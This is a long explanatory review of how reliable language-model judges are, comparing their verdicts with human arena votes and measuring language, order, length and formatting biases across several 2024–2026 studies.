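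Without human votes, the developer can't tell which of these cases applies because, as Han and Kim say, agreement looks the same in both. That is true of any single conclusion, but a developer with many comparisons would notice that Luna and Haiku agree on only 8 of 23. This would warn the developer that one of them is unreliable, but it wouldn't show which.

Adding still more judges did not help. A majority vote of all five had a tau of 0.78, lower than that of the best two judges. In the Arena team's analysis of twelve judges, voters agreed with only 60.6% of the judges' unanimous choices.

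More verdicts from the same judge didn't solve the problem either. Han and Kim repeatedly drew samples of 25, 50 or 100 battles from each system pair and checked how often each sample favored the system that voters preferred overall. They counted a sample size as sufficient if at least 95% of the draws favored that system. For Haiku and Flash-Lite, 25 verdicts were enough on 22 of the 23 pairs, while eight pairs needed 50 or more human votes.

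A judge with the same general preferences as voters can need fewer battles to identify the better system because its choices vary less than a crowd's. If 60% of voters prefer system X, such a judge might prefer it in 75% of battles, so X's lead shows up sooner. But Sonnet, Opus and Luna did not reliably identify the system voters preferred on 6, 8 and 16 pairs respectively, at any sample size. On those pairs, they either preferred the other system overall or had a preference too weak to detect. Han and Kim connect this to theoretical work showing that a judge's bias limits how many human labels it can save.

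### When every judge disagrees with the voter

All three low-cost judges picked a winner in 2,351 battles. They all disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of those battles, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent.

Judges can all disagree with the same vote without sharing a bias. If a voter picks an answer that most readers would reject, perhaps through a careless click or unusual taste, every good judge will disagree with that vote.

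A simple calculation shows that voter noise could be enough. Suppose one voter in four goes against what most readers would prefer, and each of three judges independently matches the majority preference 85% of the time. Each judge then disagrees with 32.5% of votes:

0.25 × 0.85 + 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.325

If the disagreements were independent, all three would disagree with 0.325³, or 3.4%, of votes. The actual share in this example is much higher:

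0.25 × 0.85³ + 0.75 × 0.15³ = 0.156

Both figures almost match the study's, although the judges in the example have no shared bias. The same calculation works if the voters are reliable and the judges share a mistaken preference in a quarter of battles, so we can't tell from these numbers which explanation is right.

Han and Kim give two reasons to think that voter noise plays a large part. First, all three judges reached the same wrong conclusion on only one of the 23 system pairs, where the noise in single votes should average out. Second, all three disagreed with the voter less often when voters overall had a stronger preference between the two systems. This second reason is weaker, because the judges would probably share fewer mistakes on those pairs too. Han and Kim thought of both checks after seeing the data.

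Single votes can be unreliable in other arenas too. *RSI Arena* (2026), which ran for four days online and at a conference, kept 1,291 of 1,685 votes after removing those cast too quickly for the voter to have read both answers, along with other noisy votes. Yet voters passed 100 of 102 attention checks in which one answer was off-topic, so most were paying enough attention to notice an obvious failure. If several people voted on each of a few hundred of Han and Kim's battles, the results would show how much of the shared disagreement comes from the judges.

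### French votes from compar:IA

The largest open set of French votes comes from compar:IA, an arena run by the French Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate. The site opened in October 2024 and had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by February 2026 (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, *compar:IA*, 2026). About 89% of the data is in French, compared with 1.5% of LMSYS's earlier public collection of a million conversations.

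Visitors write their own prompts or use the site's suggestions, which account for less than 6% of queries. They compare two answers from unnamed models side by side and can react to single messages or vote on the whole conversation. The site then shows the models' names and an estimate of how much energy the answers used. Taking part involves no payment or account.

The site's voters are mostly French speakers, but it collects no personal details, so nobody knows how many are native speakers. Schools and universities use the site heavily. Termignon and colleagues also warn that some visitors may not read both answers, that faster models may seem better, and that people avoid confidential work questions because their prompts may become public.

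Kargi and Salinas used these votes to test judges in French. Each judge scored both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, including factuality, completeness and fluency. Its verdict on a pair was the difference between the two average scores, calculated with the answers in both orders. The researchers used these verdicts to estimate each model's Elo rating, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning, and compared it with the rating from human votes.

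Six judges were tested on all three of the study's datasets. The table gives their averages, calculated from the published results for each judge.

| Average of six judges | Older Arena votes | 2025 Arena votes | compar:IA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Rank correlation with voters' ranking | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Rating error, simple verdicts | 46 points | 69 points | 111 points |
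| Rating error, after calibration | 18 points | 23 points | 35 points |

On single battles, the judges agreed only slightly less with French voters than with recent Arena voters. Two thirds of the drop in kappa from the older Arena set to the French set came between the two Arena sets, which have a similar mix of languages. Agreement on model rankings fell further, but the French set has 116 models, about twice as many as the older Arena set, so each model took part in fewer of the judged battles. The users and questions also differed, so we can't isolate the effect of French.

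Even a rank correlation of 0.76 is fairly high for judges that often disagreed with individual votes. Qwen3.5-27B had the lowest kappa on compar:IA, at 0.10, but its ranking was the closest to the voters', with a rank correlation of 0.85.

The rating errors are high mainly because judges rated strong models too high and weak ones too low. Kargi and Salinas attribute this to converting scores into wins and losses, which treats a 9 to 8 win the same as an 8 to 2 win. Judges agreed with voters on only 53% of battles when they gave the two answers very close scores, but on 85% when the scores differed by more than four points.

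Their method, Soft-Elo, therefore replaces each win or loss with a probability:

probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × score difference))

The researchers estimate β from human votes on other models. With a β of 0.5, a one-point lead in score counts as a 62% chance of winning, and a four-point lead as 88%. Converting leads this way cut the average error across all eight judges on the older Arena votes from 45.9 to 17.9 rating points and hardly changed the order of the models. An 18-point error would make one of two equal models appear to have about a 53% chance of winning instead of 50%.

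In French, calibration reduced the error to between 31 and 35 points for five of the seven judges. It worked badly for the two Qwen judges because the size of their score differences barely predicted whether French voters would agree. The estimated β was so low that the calibrated predictions were close to a toss-up for every battle. Their errors fell to about 48 and 50 points, but their rank correlations also fell, from 0.85 to 0.66 and from 0.81 to 0.58. Qwen3-32B changed its winner on 47% of comparisons when the order of the answers was swapped, a warning sign that was visible without any human votes. Qwen3.5-27B was steadier, so a developer would have needed French votes to discover that its score differences meant little.

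Kargi and Salinas also calculated uncertainty ranges meant to contain a model's human rating 90% of the time. Ranges calibrated on the older Arena votes contained it only 82% of the time on compar:IA, even without the Qwen judges. Recalibrating with French votes raised this to 95%.

The study also divides the older Arena battles by language. Rank correlation was 0.92 in English, 0.85 in Chinese, 0.80 in Korean and 0.67 in French. Each language's ranking was compared with the ranking from voters in all languages, and there were only 331 French prompts, compared with 13,423 in English, so these figures don't show that judges understand French worst.

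### What a draw means to a voter

About 40% of the human votes in Kargi and Salinas's main dataset are ties. With ties included, judges gave the same verdict as the voter on 44% to 49% of battles, and kappa was 0.15 to 0.23, with an average of about 0.19. When both the judge and the voter picked a winner, they agreed on 72% to 78% of battles, and kappa was 0.44 to 0.55, with an average of about 0.49.

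People also disagree with each other about ties. *BrowserArena* (2025), which compares agents that browse the web, had new annotators repeat 25 comparisons. The new annotators' majority choice matched the original vote in only 63% of the comparisons, but in all of them once ties were removed.

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) questions rating systems' usual practice of treating a draw as a sign that two models are equally good and moving their ratings closer together. If someone asks for the capital of France, a weak model and a strong one will both answer correctly, so the draw reflects how easy the question is more than how the models compare.

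They tested the idea on about 160,000 battles from three arena datasets, 30% to 40% of which were draws. They predicted each result in order, using the ratings so far. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings made the predictions more accurate by 0.5% to 3% on average, depending on the rating system, even though the predictions still had to include draws. Leaving out the same number of battles at random didn't help.

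The improvement is small. For example, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3% with the Bradley–Terry model on one dataset. But if draws were good evidence that two models are equal, we would expect accuracy to fall.

Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 prompts. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two competing models' ratings made almost no difference to the chance of a draw. The difficulty ratings are GPT-4.1's, and voters may have found different prompts easy.

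Their analysis treats all draws alike, but a voter who clicks "tie" may be happy with both answers, while one who clicks "both are bad" is happy with neither. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) show that the distinction matters. They studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models that had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, against an overall average of 17%. The share of ties did not change, and in 2024 the stronger model's share of the remaining votes was steady.

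Among 14 pairs of models with many votes in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. The rise appeared in each of the seven most common languages, and also when the researchers followed the same voters over time. They conclude that people's standards rose as they got used to better models.

A judge that can answer only A, B or tie cannot report that both answers are poor. If it kept choosing the better of two poor answers, its measured agreement with all voters would fall as more of them rejected both, even though the judge had not changed. Han and Kim avoided this problem by removing every draw, so their results don't show whether a judge can recognize that neither answer is good enough.

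## What happens when only the language of an answer changes

A controlled experiment can change the language of an answer while keeping its content fixed, which a comparison of arena votes can't do. Researchers translate a prompt and its two answers, then show the judge each version separately. If the same answer is better in both English and Chinese, a reliable judge should pick it both times. These tests need no human raters, so they can cover thousands of comparisons in dozens of languages. But they are valid only if translation doesn't change which answer is better.

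### One set of pairs in three versions

Judge-LS, a test from June 2026, starts with LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of English answers with gold labels for which answer follows the instruction better. A language model rewrote each pair in Chinese and in a mix of Chinese and English, such as a Chinese programmer might write when leaving software terms in English. Four judges compared the answers in every version and in both orders. They were told not to favour a language, length, level of politeness or format unless it was relevant.

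The first two columns of figures show how often each judge's verdict differed from its English verdict on the same pair. The last column shows how often the judge's English verdict changed when the answers switched places.

| Judge | Changed in Chinese | Changed in mixed text | Changed by order swap, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 14.2% | 12.3% | 13.6% |
| DeepSeek | 11.1% | 10.7% | 9.3% |
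| Gemini Flash | 11.1% | 12.2% | 10.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 14.4% | 12.9% | 15.0% |

Translating a pair of answers affected these judges' verdicts about as much as swapping the order of the answers. Order also had a larger effect when the text was not entirely in English. On average, a swap changed 12.1% of verdicts in English, 14.9% in Chinese and 18.1% in mixed text.

All four judges were most accurate in English. On LLMBar's ordinary pairs, average accuracy fell from 92.7% in English to 87.9% in Chinese and 88.6% in mixed text. The rest of LLMBar consists of adversarial pairs, in which the worse answer looks convincing. In Chinese, verdicts changed on 12.9% of ordinary pairs and 11.8% of one adversarial group, so Judge-LS is only partly right to describe adversarial pairs as less stable. Even a pair that is easy in English may get a different verdict in Chinese.

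### How much of the change is noise?

A judge may also change its verdict when it sees exactly the same text twice. Judge-LS collected 13,408 verdicts, or eight per pair from each judge. Six came from showing three versions in two orders each, and two came from a separate test of translated answers. No judge therefore saw the English version twice in the same order, so the results don't show how often verdicts change by chance.

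Other studies suggest that the amount of noise depends heavily on the judge and its settings. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran each comparison ten times at temperature 0, which should remove randomness from a model's output. Gemini 2.5 Pro still flipped about 5% of its verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5% and 10%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped only 0.13% on one benchmark. Noise can be much greater at temperature 1. Norman and colleagues cite tests in which judges repeated their verdict as little as 70% of the time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran GPT-4.1-mini at that setting on 29 tasks and found flip rates above 20% on eight of them, though many other verdicts never changed.

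Noise could therefore explain anywhere from almost none to a large part of the changes in Judge-LS, but the accuracy figures narrow that range. If a judge repeats a set of comparisons, its accuracy stays the same on average, because lucky and unlucky changes cancel out. On the ordinary pairs, 12.9% of verdicts changed in Chinese and accuracy fell by 4.8 points. Even if noise caused every change that cancelled out, the remaining 4.8 points, more than a third of the changed verdicts, would need another explanation. The drop is also unlikely to be due to chance in the sample, since accuracy changed significantly for every judge in both versions (p of about 0.01 or less).

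Mistranslation is one possible explanation. For example, if an instruction asks for a sentence in which every word starts with the same letter, both answers might fail it once translated into Chinese. An automatic check flagged 19 pairs for missing text, much shorter text or altered numbers, and removing them lowered the rates of change by 0.6 to 1.6 points. But no bilingual reader checked whether the better English answer was still better in translation.

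Any rewording might also have changed some verdicts. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared judges' verdicts on translations and on paraphrases in the same language. On several safety criteria, the judges were often less consistent across paraphrases than across translations. Judge-LS would need an English paraphrase of each pair to separate the effect of Chinese from that of new wording.

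Disagreement between languages also seems to contain useful information, not just noise. In *When Languages Disagree*, a vote over repeated runs in one language barely improved a judge's accuracy, but a method that drew on its judgments in several languages raised accuracy from 67.0% to 72.9% on one test.

### An answer against its own translation

Judge-LS tested whether the judges prefer English, which could make them less accurate in Chinese. It showed each judge a correct answer next to a translation of that answer. The right verdict was a tie, and most verdicts were ties. When a judge did pick a winner, it more often picked the Chinese version.

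These judges were therefore less reliable in Chinese but showed no general preference for English. The result covers only correct answers and one pair of languages, and in a different test judges favored English in many cases.

### Right and wrong answers in 15 languages

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, used exam questions professionally translated into 14 languages. They paired each question's correct option with a wrong one and kept 11,478 questions that were available in every language. Seven judges, including GPT-5.1 and two models built for judging, had to reply with only "1" or "2", with no ties or explanations allowed.

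In the first setting, the question and both answers were in the same language. Accuracy was highest in European languages, lower in Asian ones and lowest in Swahili and Yoruba. It was lower in Chinese and Japanese than in Italian, although the web has more Chinese and Japanese text than Italian. The researchers suggest that similarity to English may matter as well as the amount of training data.

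The gap between English and other languages was smallest in mathematics and engineering and largest in subjects such as psychology, business and economics. Numbers and technical notation change little in translation, while a question about business depends more on its wording. But the test also measures knowledge, so a judge that doesn't know the answer to an economics question in Yoruba will choose badly even if it can compare two ordinary chatbot replies well.

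The more recent *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) also found the most trouble in languages with little training data. It measured how often a judge called Jev gave an answer the same verdict in English and in 22 other languages. Jev was nearly as consistent as GPT-6.1 in languages with moderate or large amounts of training data, but fell further behind in most languages with little. Albanian was an exception, with 96.8% of verdicts matching those in English.

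In their second setting, Zhou, Luo and colleagues had the judges choose between an English answer and one in another language. Sometimes the English answer was correct and sometimes the other one was. The difference in the judges' accuracy between the two cases measures their preference for English.

Suppose a judge gets 85 of 100 questions right when the correct answer is in English, and 75 of 100 right when it is in Chinese. Its preference for English is the difference, 10 points. The judge picked the English answer 85 times in the first set and 25 times in the second, or 55% of the time overall. An unbiased judge with the same overall accuracy would have picked it 50% of the time.

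Most judges preferred English answers when the question was also in English. When the question was in the non-English language, the results varied. Aya Expanse almost always leaned toward English, while M-Prometheus, a multilingual judge, almost always leaned toward the language of the question. The summary that "most models favor English answers" therefore leaves out an important condition, the language of the question. It also rests partly on GPT-5.1 results collected with the answers in only one order, so a preference for the first or second answer could have affected them.

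The preference for Chinese in Judge-LS doesn't necessarily contradict this. Its judges could call a tie, and both answers had the same meaning. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, a judge that could not identify the correct option still had to pick one, and the language may have decided its choice. The two studies also used different judges.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues also conclude that the language of the answers matters more than the language of the question. Their definitions support this in the mixed-language test. In the same-language test, however, the formula for the "question effect" subtracts accuracy with translated answers, and the formula for the "answer effect" subtracts accuracy with a translated question. If the researchers calculated the effects as printed, their conclusion for the same-language test should be reversed.

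### Does familiarity explain the preference?

Judges tend to favour familiar text, and English is usually familiar to them. Their preference for English could therefore be a preference for familiar wording. The standard measure of familiarity is perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict each word from the words before it.

An exam option may have high perplexity just because the model would normally phrase its answer differently. Zhou, Luo and colleagues therefore asked each judge the question without any options and had GPT-4.1 insert the correct and wrong answers into the judge's own phrasing. They measured perplexity only on the words that carried the answer. Then they fitted two models of the judge's preference, meaning how much more probable it found one choice than the other:

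preference = constant + a × perplexity gap

preference = constant + a × perplexity gap + a separate amount for each language

The second model predicted preferences better than the first, which suggests that familiarity doesn't account for the whole bias. The improvement was especially large for Yoruba and much smaller for Chinese. When M-Prometheus compared English and Chinese answers, the correlation between the perplexity gap and the preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity explained roughly 9% to 16% of the variation.

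So familiarity probably explains some of the bias but not all. The size of the remainder is uncertain, because the researchers could not check all of GPT-4.1's phrasing. They acknowledge that errors in the perplexity measurements would make familiarity look less important and language look more important. Perplexity also measures how predictable text is to the model, so a sentence might have high perplexity for the judge even though a Yoruba speaker finds it perfectly fluent.

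### The same answer with a different score

Direct scoring can produce errors that pairwise comparison hides. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) used four language-model judges and four reward models to score the same 400 answers in each of 23 languages. The judges gave marks from 1 to 5, and the reward models used their own scales.

The judges' average score was 3.71 in Hindi and 3.51 in Greek, but 3.25 in English and 3.20 in Italian. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's share of web text and its average score was −0.81, so languages with less text usually scored higher. The study classes all 23 languages as high- or mid-resource, and none is as poorly represented in training data as Bashkir.

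A half-point shift can matter a great deal if a developer uses one pass mark for every language. Suppose the pass mark is 3.5, and a judge scores five answers in English, then scores each exactly 0.5 higher when it reads them in Hindi.

| Answer | English score | Passes? | Hindi score | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | No | 2.5 | No |
| B | 2.6 | No | 3.1 | No |
| C | 3.2 | No | 3.7 | Yes |
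| D | 3.8 | Yes | 4.3 | Yes |
| E | 4.4 | Yes | 4.9 | Yes |

The judge accepts 40% of the answers in English and 60% in Hindi. But it ranks them in the same order in both languages, so a pairwise test would show no difference.

The real differences were larger. With the pass mark at the median score, the gap in acceptance rate between the most and least accepted languages averaged 43 percentage points on difficult chat prompts and 20 on reasoning prompts across the four reward models. On safety prompts, one reward model accepted 23% of answers in English and 67% in Ukrainian, while its pairwise accuracy was 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian.

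One of those prompts asked why free speech leads to hate speech. In both languages, the reward model correctly scored an answer that questioned the premise higher than one that accepted it. But it gave the worse answer −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so a filter with a single pass mark between those scores would block the English version and let the Ukrainian one through.

Pairwise accuracy wasn't always stable, though. On chat prompts, one reward model fell from 97% in English to 56% in Hebrew, and another from 99% to 74%. The language-model judges varied less, but equal scores counted as correct, which can make judges that give only whole-number scores look more accurate because their scores tie more often.

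Subtracting each language's average shift from its scores reduced the gap in acceptance from 33.4 to 11.6 points on average. The researchers also report that this removed 100% of the variation between the languages' average scores, but subtracting the shifts makes those averages equal by definition. The remaining gap is more informative, because subtracting an average does not correct for scores being more spread out in English than in Persian or Hindi, or for some answers gaining more from translation than others. A correction also requires software that can identify the language. When the researchers applied the English pass mark to text that mixed English and Hindi, acceptance rose from the intended 50% to 75%.

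### Why other studies found lower scores

Zhou, Luo and colleagues cite several studies in which judges gave lower scores to answers in low-resource languages, the opposite of what Zhou, Resck and colleagues found. The results may conflict because Zhou, Resck and colleagues analysed scores only for the worse answer in each pair. Their main result shows that judges are more generous to poor answers in some languages, but judges could still give lower scores to good answers in those languages.

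*MM-EVAL* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024), an early multilingual test set for judges, found both effects. It tested 12 judges and reward models in 18 languages, with a separate consistency test in 122. In the consistency test, judges scored a coherent reading exercise and a nonsensical one made by shuffling passages, questions and answers. In languages with less training data, they tended to score the coherent exercise lower and the nonsensical one higher.

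Prometheus 2 gave one good exercise a score of 5 in English and 1 in Malayalam, where its feedback described the question as "disconnected from the passage". It gave a nonsensical exercise a 1 in English and a 5 in Amharic, where its feedback described the passage as supporting the question well. When a judge can't interpret the text, its scores seem to move toward the middle on average, which would raise low scores and lower high ones. This also fits the narrower spread of scores in some of the later study's lower-resource languages.

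*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* translated the scoring instructions along with the answers, so the change in instructions may also have affected the judges' scores. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) compared instructions in English with instructions in the language of the answer. With the latter, the average score Gemma 3 gave to identical answers rose by 0.83 points, while the average Aya Expanse gave fell by 0.32. Translated instructions can't explain the results for the reward models, which received none.

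### When a changed verdict is right

The experiments in this section measure consistency across languages or agreement with preset labels. Unlike the Indian and Bashkir studies, none of them asked native speakers what they thought of the answers. This matters because a translation can keep the meaning of an answer and still make it worse.

Suppose an English speaker asks a model to write an apology to a customer and prefers reply A because it sounds warmer than reply B. In Korean, the translation of A uses a level of politeness that would offend the customer, while the translation of B sounds natural, so a Korean reader would choose B. A judge that switches from A to B has made the right choice, but a consistency test counts the switch as an error.

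Translation quality is therefore central, and researchers don't always agree about it. Zhou, Resck and colleagues say professionals translated all of the benchmark they used, while Son, Yoon and colleagues describe the same benchmark as machine-translated. Son's team warned in 2024 that translation errors can make the original labels wrong.

Judges may also fail to notice when a translation reads badly. In *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in 30 languages. They gave GPT-4o a human-written text and a version of it that software had translated into another language and back, then counted how often it preferred the machine version in both presentation orders. The bias toward machine text was small in high-resource languages and much stronger in low-resource ones.

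A judge with this weakness could do well on a consistency test because it ignores awkward phrasing that would change a native speaker's verdict. The back-translation check on GPT-5-mini did not account for awkward phrasing either. To find out which changed verdicts are mistakes, researchers could ask native speakers to choose between the translated answers without seeing the English labels. They could then count how often the judge changed its verdict when the speakers did and when they did not.

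## Order, length and formatting

A judge's verdict can also change when a paragraph becomes a list, a few empty sentences are added, or an answer moves from first place to second, even if the answer's language and content stay the same. People respond to some of these changes too, so a judge that responds to them doesn't necessarily disagree with people.

### Looking for biases where people and judges disagree

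*Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) introduced known biases into judging tasks and measured how often the judge's verdict stayed the same. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to look for biases that nobody had listed yet. Neither method starts from human choices, so either could treat a preference that most readers share as a bias.

In *Auditing the Judge*, a study from Yonsei University and Microsoft, Koo, Jung and colleagues (2026) collect comparisons in which people and judges picked different answers, and search them for features that could explain the judges' choices. They then take comparisons on which people and the judge agreed, rewrite the input to change one feature, and ask the judge again. The reversal rate is the share of these comparisons in which the verdict changes. Because the judge agreed with people at the start, each reversal is a move away from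 the human choice.

According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026), the first step used 1,830 "unanimous mismatches" from five public datasets. The average reversal rates for five features of presentation were:

| Feature | Average reversal rate |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
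| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

The average for all five features is 16.0%. The news report's summary gives it as 28.6%, but the report's breakdown shows that this figure is for lists alone. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, reversed 39.4% of its verdicts when answers became comprehensive lists. In a separate test, it reversed 36.6% when the length of the answers changed.

These rates include some ordinary inconsistency. Some judges change 5% of their verdicts when they read the same text twice, so they would show a reversal rate of about 5% even for a feature they ignored. The effect of lists is too large for inconsistency to explain, but inconsistency may explain the effects of jargon and narrative structure.

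The rewriting could also change which answer people prefer. A comprehensive list may cover more than the paragraph it replaces, so a reader who originally chose the other answer might switch too. Because the existing human verdicts are about the original answers, new verdicts on the rewritten pairs would be needed to show how many of the judge's reversals are mistakes.

### Formatting has a large effect when the content is equal

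Sadman Kabir Soumik (2026) measured similar effects in five judges. The study, *Judging the Judges*, is unrelated to the search study of the same name. The two answers in each test pair had equivalent content, so the right verdict was always a tie. In one set of 50 pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other. In another set, one answer was plain prose and the other used markdown, a simple code for headings, bold type and bullet points.

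Each score below is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it chose the other one. A score of 0 means no overall preference, and 1 means the judge always chose the longer or formatted answer.

| Judge | Preference for length | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
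| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

GPT-4o had almost no preference for length or markdown here, but had high reversal rates in *Auditing the Judge*. These results can both hold because a reversal rate counts changes in both directions, while in Soumik's score opposite changes cancel out. The list rewrites may also have changed more than the layout, so GPT-4o's 39.4% is weak evidence that it prefers the list format itself.

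Soumik had two annotators judge 30 of the pairs to test whether people also prefer markdown. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for four of the model judges and 53% for GPT-4o. With so few pairs, the margin of error on the human figure is at least 12 points, so people may have no preference or a fairly strong one. The judges at the top of the range clearly favor markdown more than people do.

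More capable judges are less sensitive to order and padding. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight judges on LLMBar, the set of English pairs that Judge-LS translated. Reversing the order changed 32% of verdicts for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, but only 12% to 15% for MiniMax's models. The study's score for length bias, based on adding the same harmless filler to answers, fell from 0.55 to about 0.13. Formatting bias didn't follow this pattern in Soumik's results, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had the strongest preference for markdown.

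Judges also disagree with people when quality is a matter of taste. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories by reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, with stories by other models. Excluding ties, five versions of the judge preferred the reasoning models' stories 87% to 99% of the time on average, while people preferred them 58% of the time. The study links the judges' preference partly to surface style. The people also differed widely from one another, which the judges' near-unanimous verdicts did not reflect.

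### What an order swap repairs

Suppose a judge compares systems X and Y on 100 prompts. It picks X on 42 and Y on 28, regardless of the order of the answers. On the other 30, it picks whichever answer comes first.

| How the tester runs the comparison | X wins | Y wins | Ties | X's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X always first | 72 | 28 | 0 | 72% |
| Y always first | 42 | 58 | 0 | 42% |
| Both orders, disagreements count as ties | 42 | 28 | 30 | 57% |

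Swapping the order removes the advantage of going first by giving X a score of 57%, halfway between 72% and 42%. But it doesn't show which answer is better in the 30 unstable pairs. If people prefer X in 24 of those and agree with the judge on all the others, X's true win rate is 66%, so the 57% score understates X's lead even though the comparison is fair to both systems.

A judge can also be unstable without favouring either position overall. In another paper called *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues therefore measure separately whether a judge repeats its verdict on identical input, whether it keeps its verdict when the order changes, and whether its inconsistent verdicts favour one position. A judge that changes 20% of its verdicts when the answers are swapped, half in favour of the first position and half in favour of the second, does badly on the second measure and well on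 the third.

Soumik called position bias negligible, at 0.04 or less in all five judges, while other studies of recent judges still find that order changes more than a tenth of verdicts. The test design partly explains the difference. Soumik gave the judges two identical answers, which makes a tie the obvious verdict. Order has more influence when the answers differ and the choice is close.

Repeating a comparison in the same order won't show whether the verdict depends on that order. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four small open judges gave the same verdicts when given 100 pairs again in the same order. Swapping the two answers in each pair changed between 19 and 47 of the 100 verdicts, depending on the judge.

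The extra ties can lower a judge's measured accuracy on a test set that contains no ties, even though the judge evaluates the answers as well as before. On LLMBar, one answer is always better, so every correct verdict that an order swap turns into a tie counts as an error.

Counting verdicts that change with the order as ties can raise agreement with human votes that include ties, but partly by chance. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of answers, and 63% of their disagreements were between a tie and a clear choice. When two people both picked a winner, they agreed fairly well, with an average kappa of 0.68. A tie that comes from an unstable judge may therefore match one person's vote but not another's. Reporting the share of verdicts that changed with the order is more informative than counting them as ties without saying so.

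### Removing the effect of length

Testers can't swap length as they swap order, but they can estimate its effect and subtract it. Dubois and colleagues introduced this method in 2024 as the length-controlled win rate, for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares each model with the same reference model. The core of it is a logistic regression, which relates the odds of winning to the difference in length:

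log(odds that X wins) = a + b × (extra length of X's answer)

The odds are wins divided by losses. The constant *a* measures how well X would do if both answers were equally long, and *b* measures how much extra length helps.

Suppose X's answers are always longer than Y's. When they are 100 words longer, X wins 180 comparisons and loses 100, so its odds of winning are 1.8. When they are 200 words longer, X wins 270 and loses 100, so its odds are 2.7. The extra 100 words multiply the odds by 1.5, so at equal length the model predicts odds of 1.8 / 1.5 = 1.2, a win rate of 55%. Without correcting for length, X's win rate is 450 out of 650, or 69%.

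The 55% is a prediction about answers that X never wrote. It assumes that the trend continues down to equal length and that length itself caused the extra wins. If X wrote its longest answers to the prompts that needed the most explanation, and explained them well, the correction removes wins that X deserved. Restricting a comparison to answers of similar length, as Yoon and colleagues did in the three-language study, has the same problem.

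Length often carries information about quality. When Soumik cut answers short, all five judges, including those that did not favor padded answers, preferred the longer, complete version in at least 88% of pairs.

Koo and colleagues extend the regression to the other features in their study. They estimate how strongly each feature sways a judge, then subtract that amount from the judge's preference without retraining the judge. EconoTimes reports that this corrected about 31.8% of the shifts in preference that the biases caused.

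### Should a judge share people's tastes?

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier work in which rich formatting and fake references swayed human judges as well as language models. It also notes that reward models favour longer answers. Developers usually train those models on human choices, so the preference for length may come from people.

Removing such a preference from a judge can therefore lower its agreement with voters. Suppose that in 20 of 100 pairs, most voters choose a long, well-formatted answer that contains a mistake, while careful readers choose the plain, correct one. On the other 80 pairs, the judge agrees with both groups 75% of the time. If the judge chooses the long answer in all 20 pairs, it agrees with voters on 80 pairs overall and with careful readers on 60. If a correction makes it choose the correct answer in all 20, it agrees with voters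 on 60 and with careful readers on 80. A developer who looked only at votes would conclude that the correction had made the judge much worse.

Dubois and colleagues found that controlling for length brought AlpacaEval's ranking of models closer to Chatbot Arena's. We would expect this if AlpacaEval's judge had valued length more than Chatbot Arena's voters did.

One position is that judges should match human preferences, because people read the answers and a clear layout or a fuller explanation is part of what they want. *Auditing the Judge* leans toward this position, since it looks for biases only where judges and people disagree. On this view, if a judge chooses markdown 90% of the time and people choose it 57% of the time, a correction should remove only the 33-point difference.

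The other position is that a judge should respond to substance alone. A voter in a hurry may not notice that a tidy answer is wrong, and a judge that copies the voter will repeat the mistake thousands of times. Koo and colleagues point out that if a developer then trains a model to score well with the judge, the model may learn to write long, formal, heavily structured answers. Zheng and colleagues adopted this position in their 2023 prompt, which told the judge to ignore length, but they then compared its verdicts with votes from people who were free to reward length.

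The purpose of the test should decide whose preferences the judge needs to match. A company that wants to know which answer its customers will choose needs a judge that matches those customers, including their taste for bullet points, while a company training a medical assistant needs one that matches readers who have checked the facts. For a judge that stands in for native speakers, the natural target is the speakers' actual preferences, including those about formatting. The raters have to read both answers properly, though, and nobody can guarantee that in a public arena.

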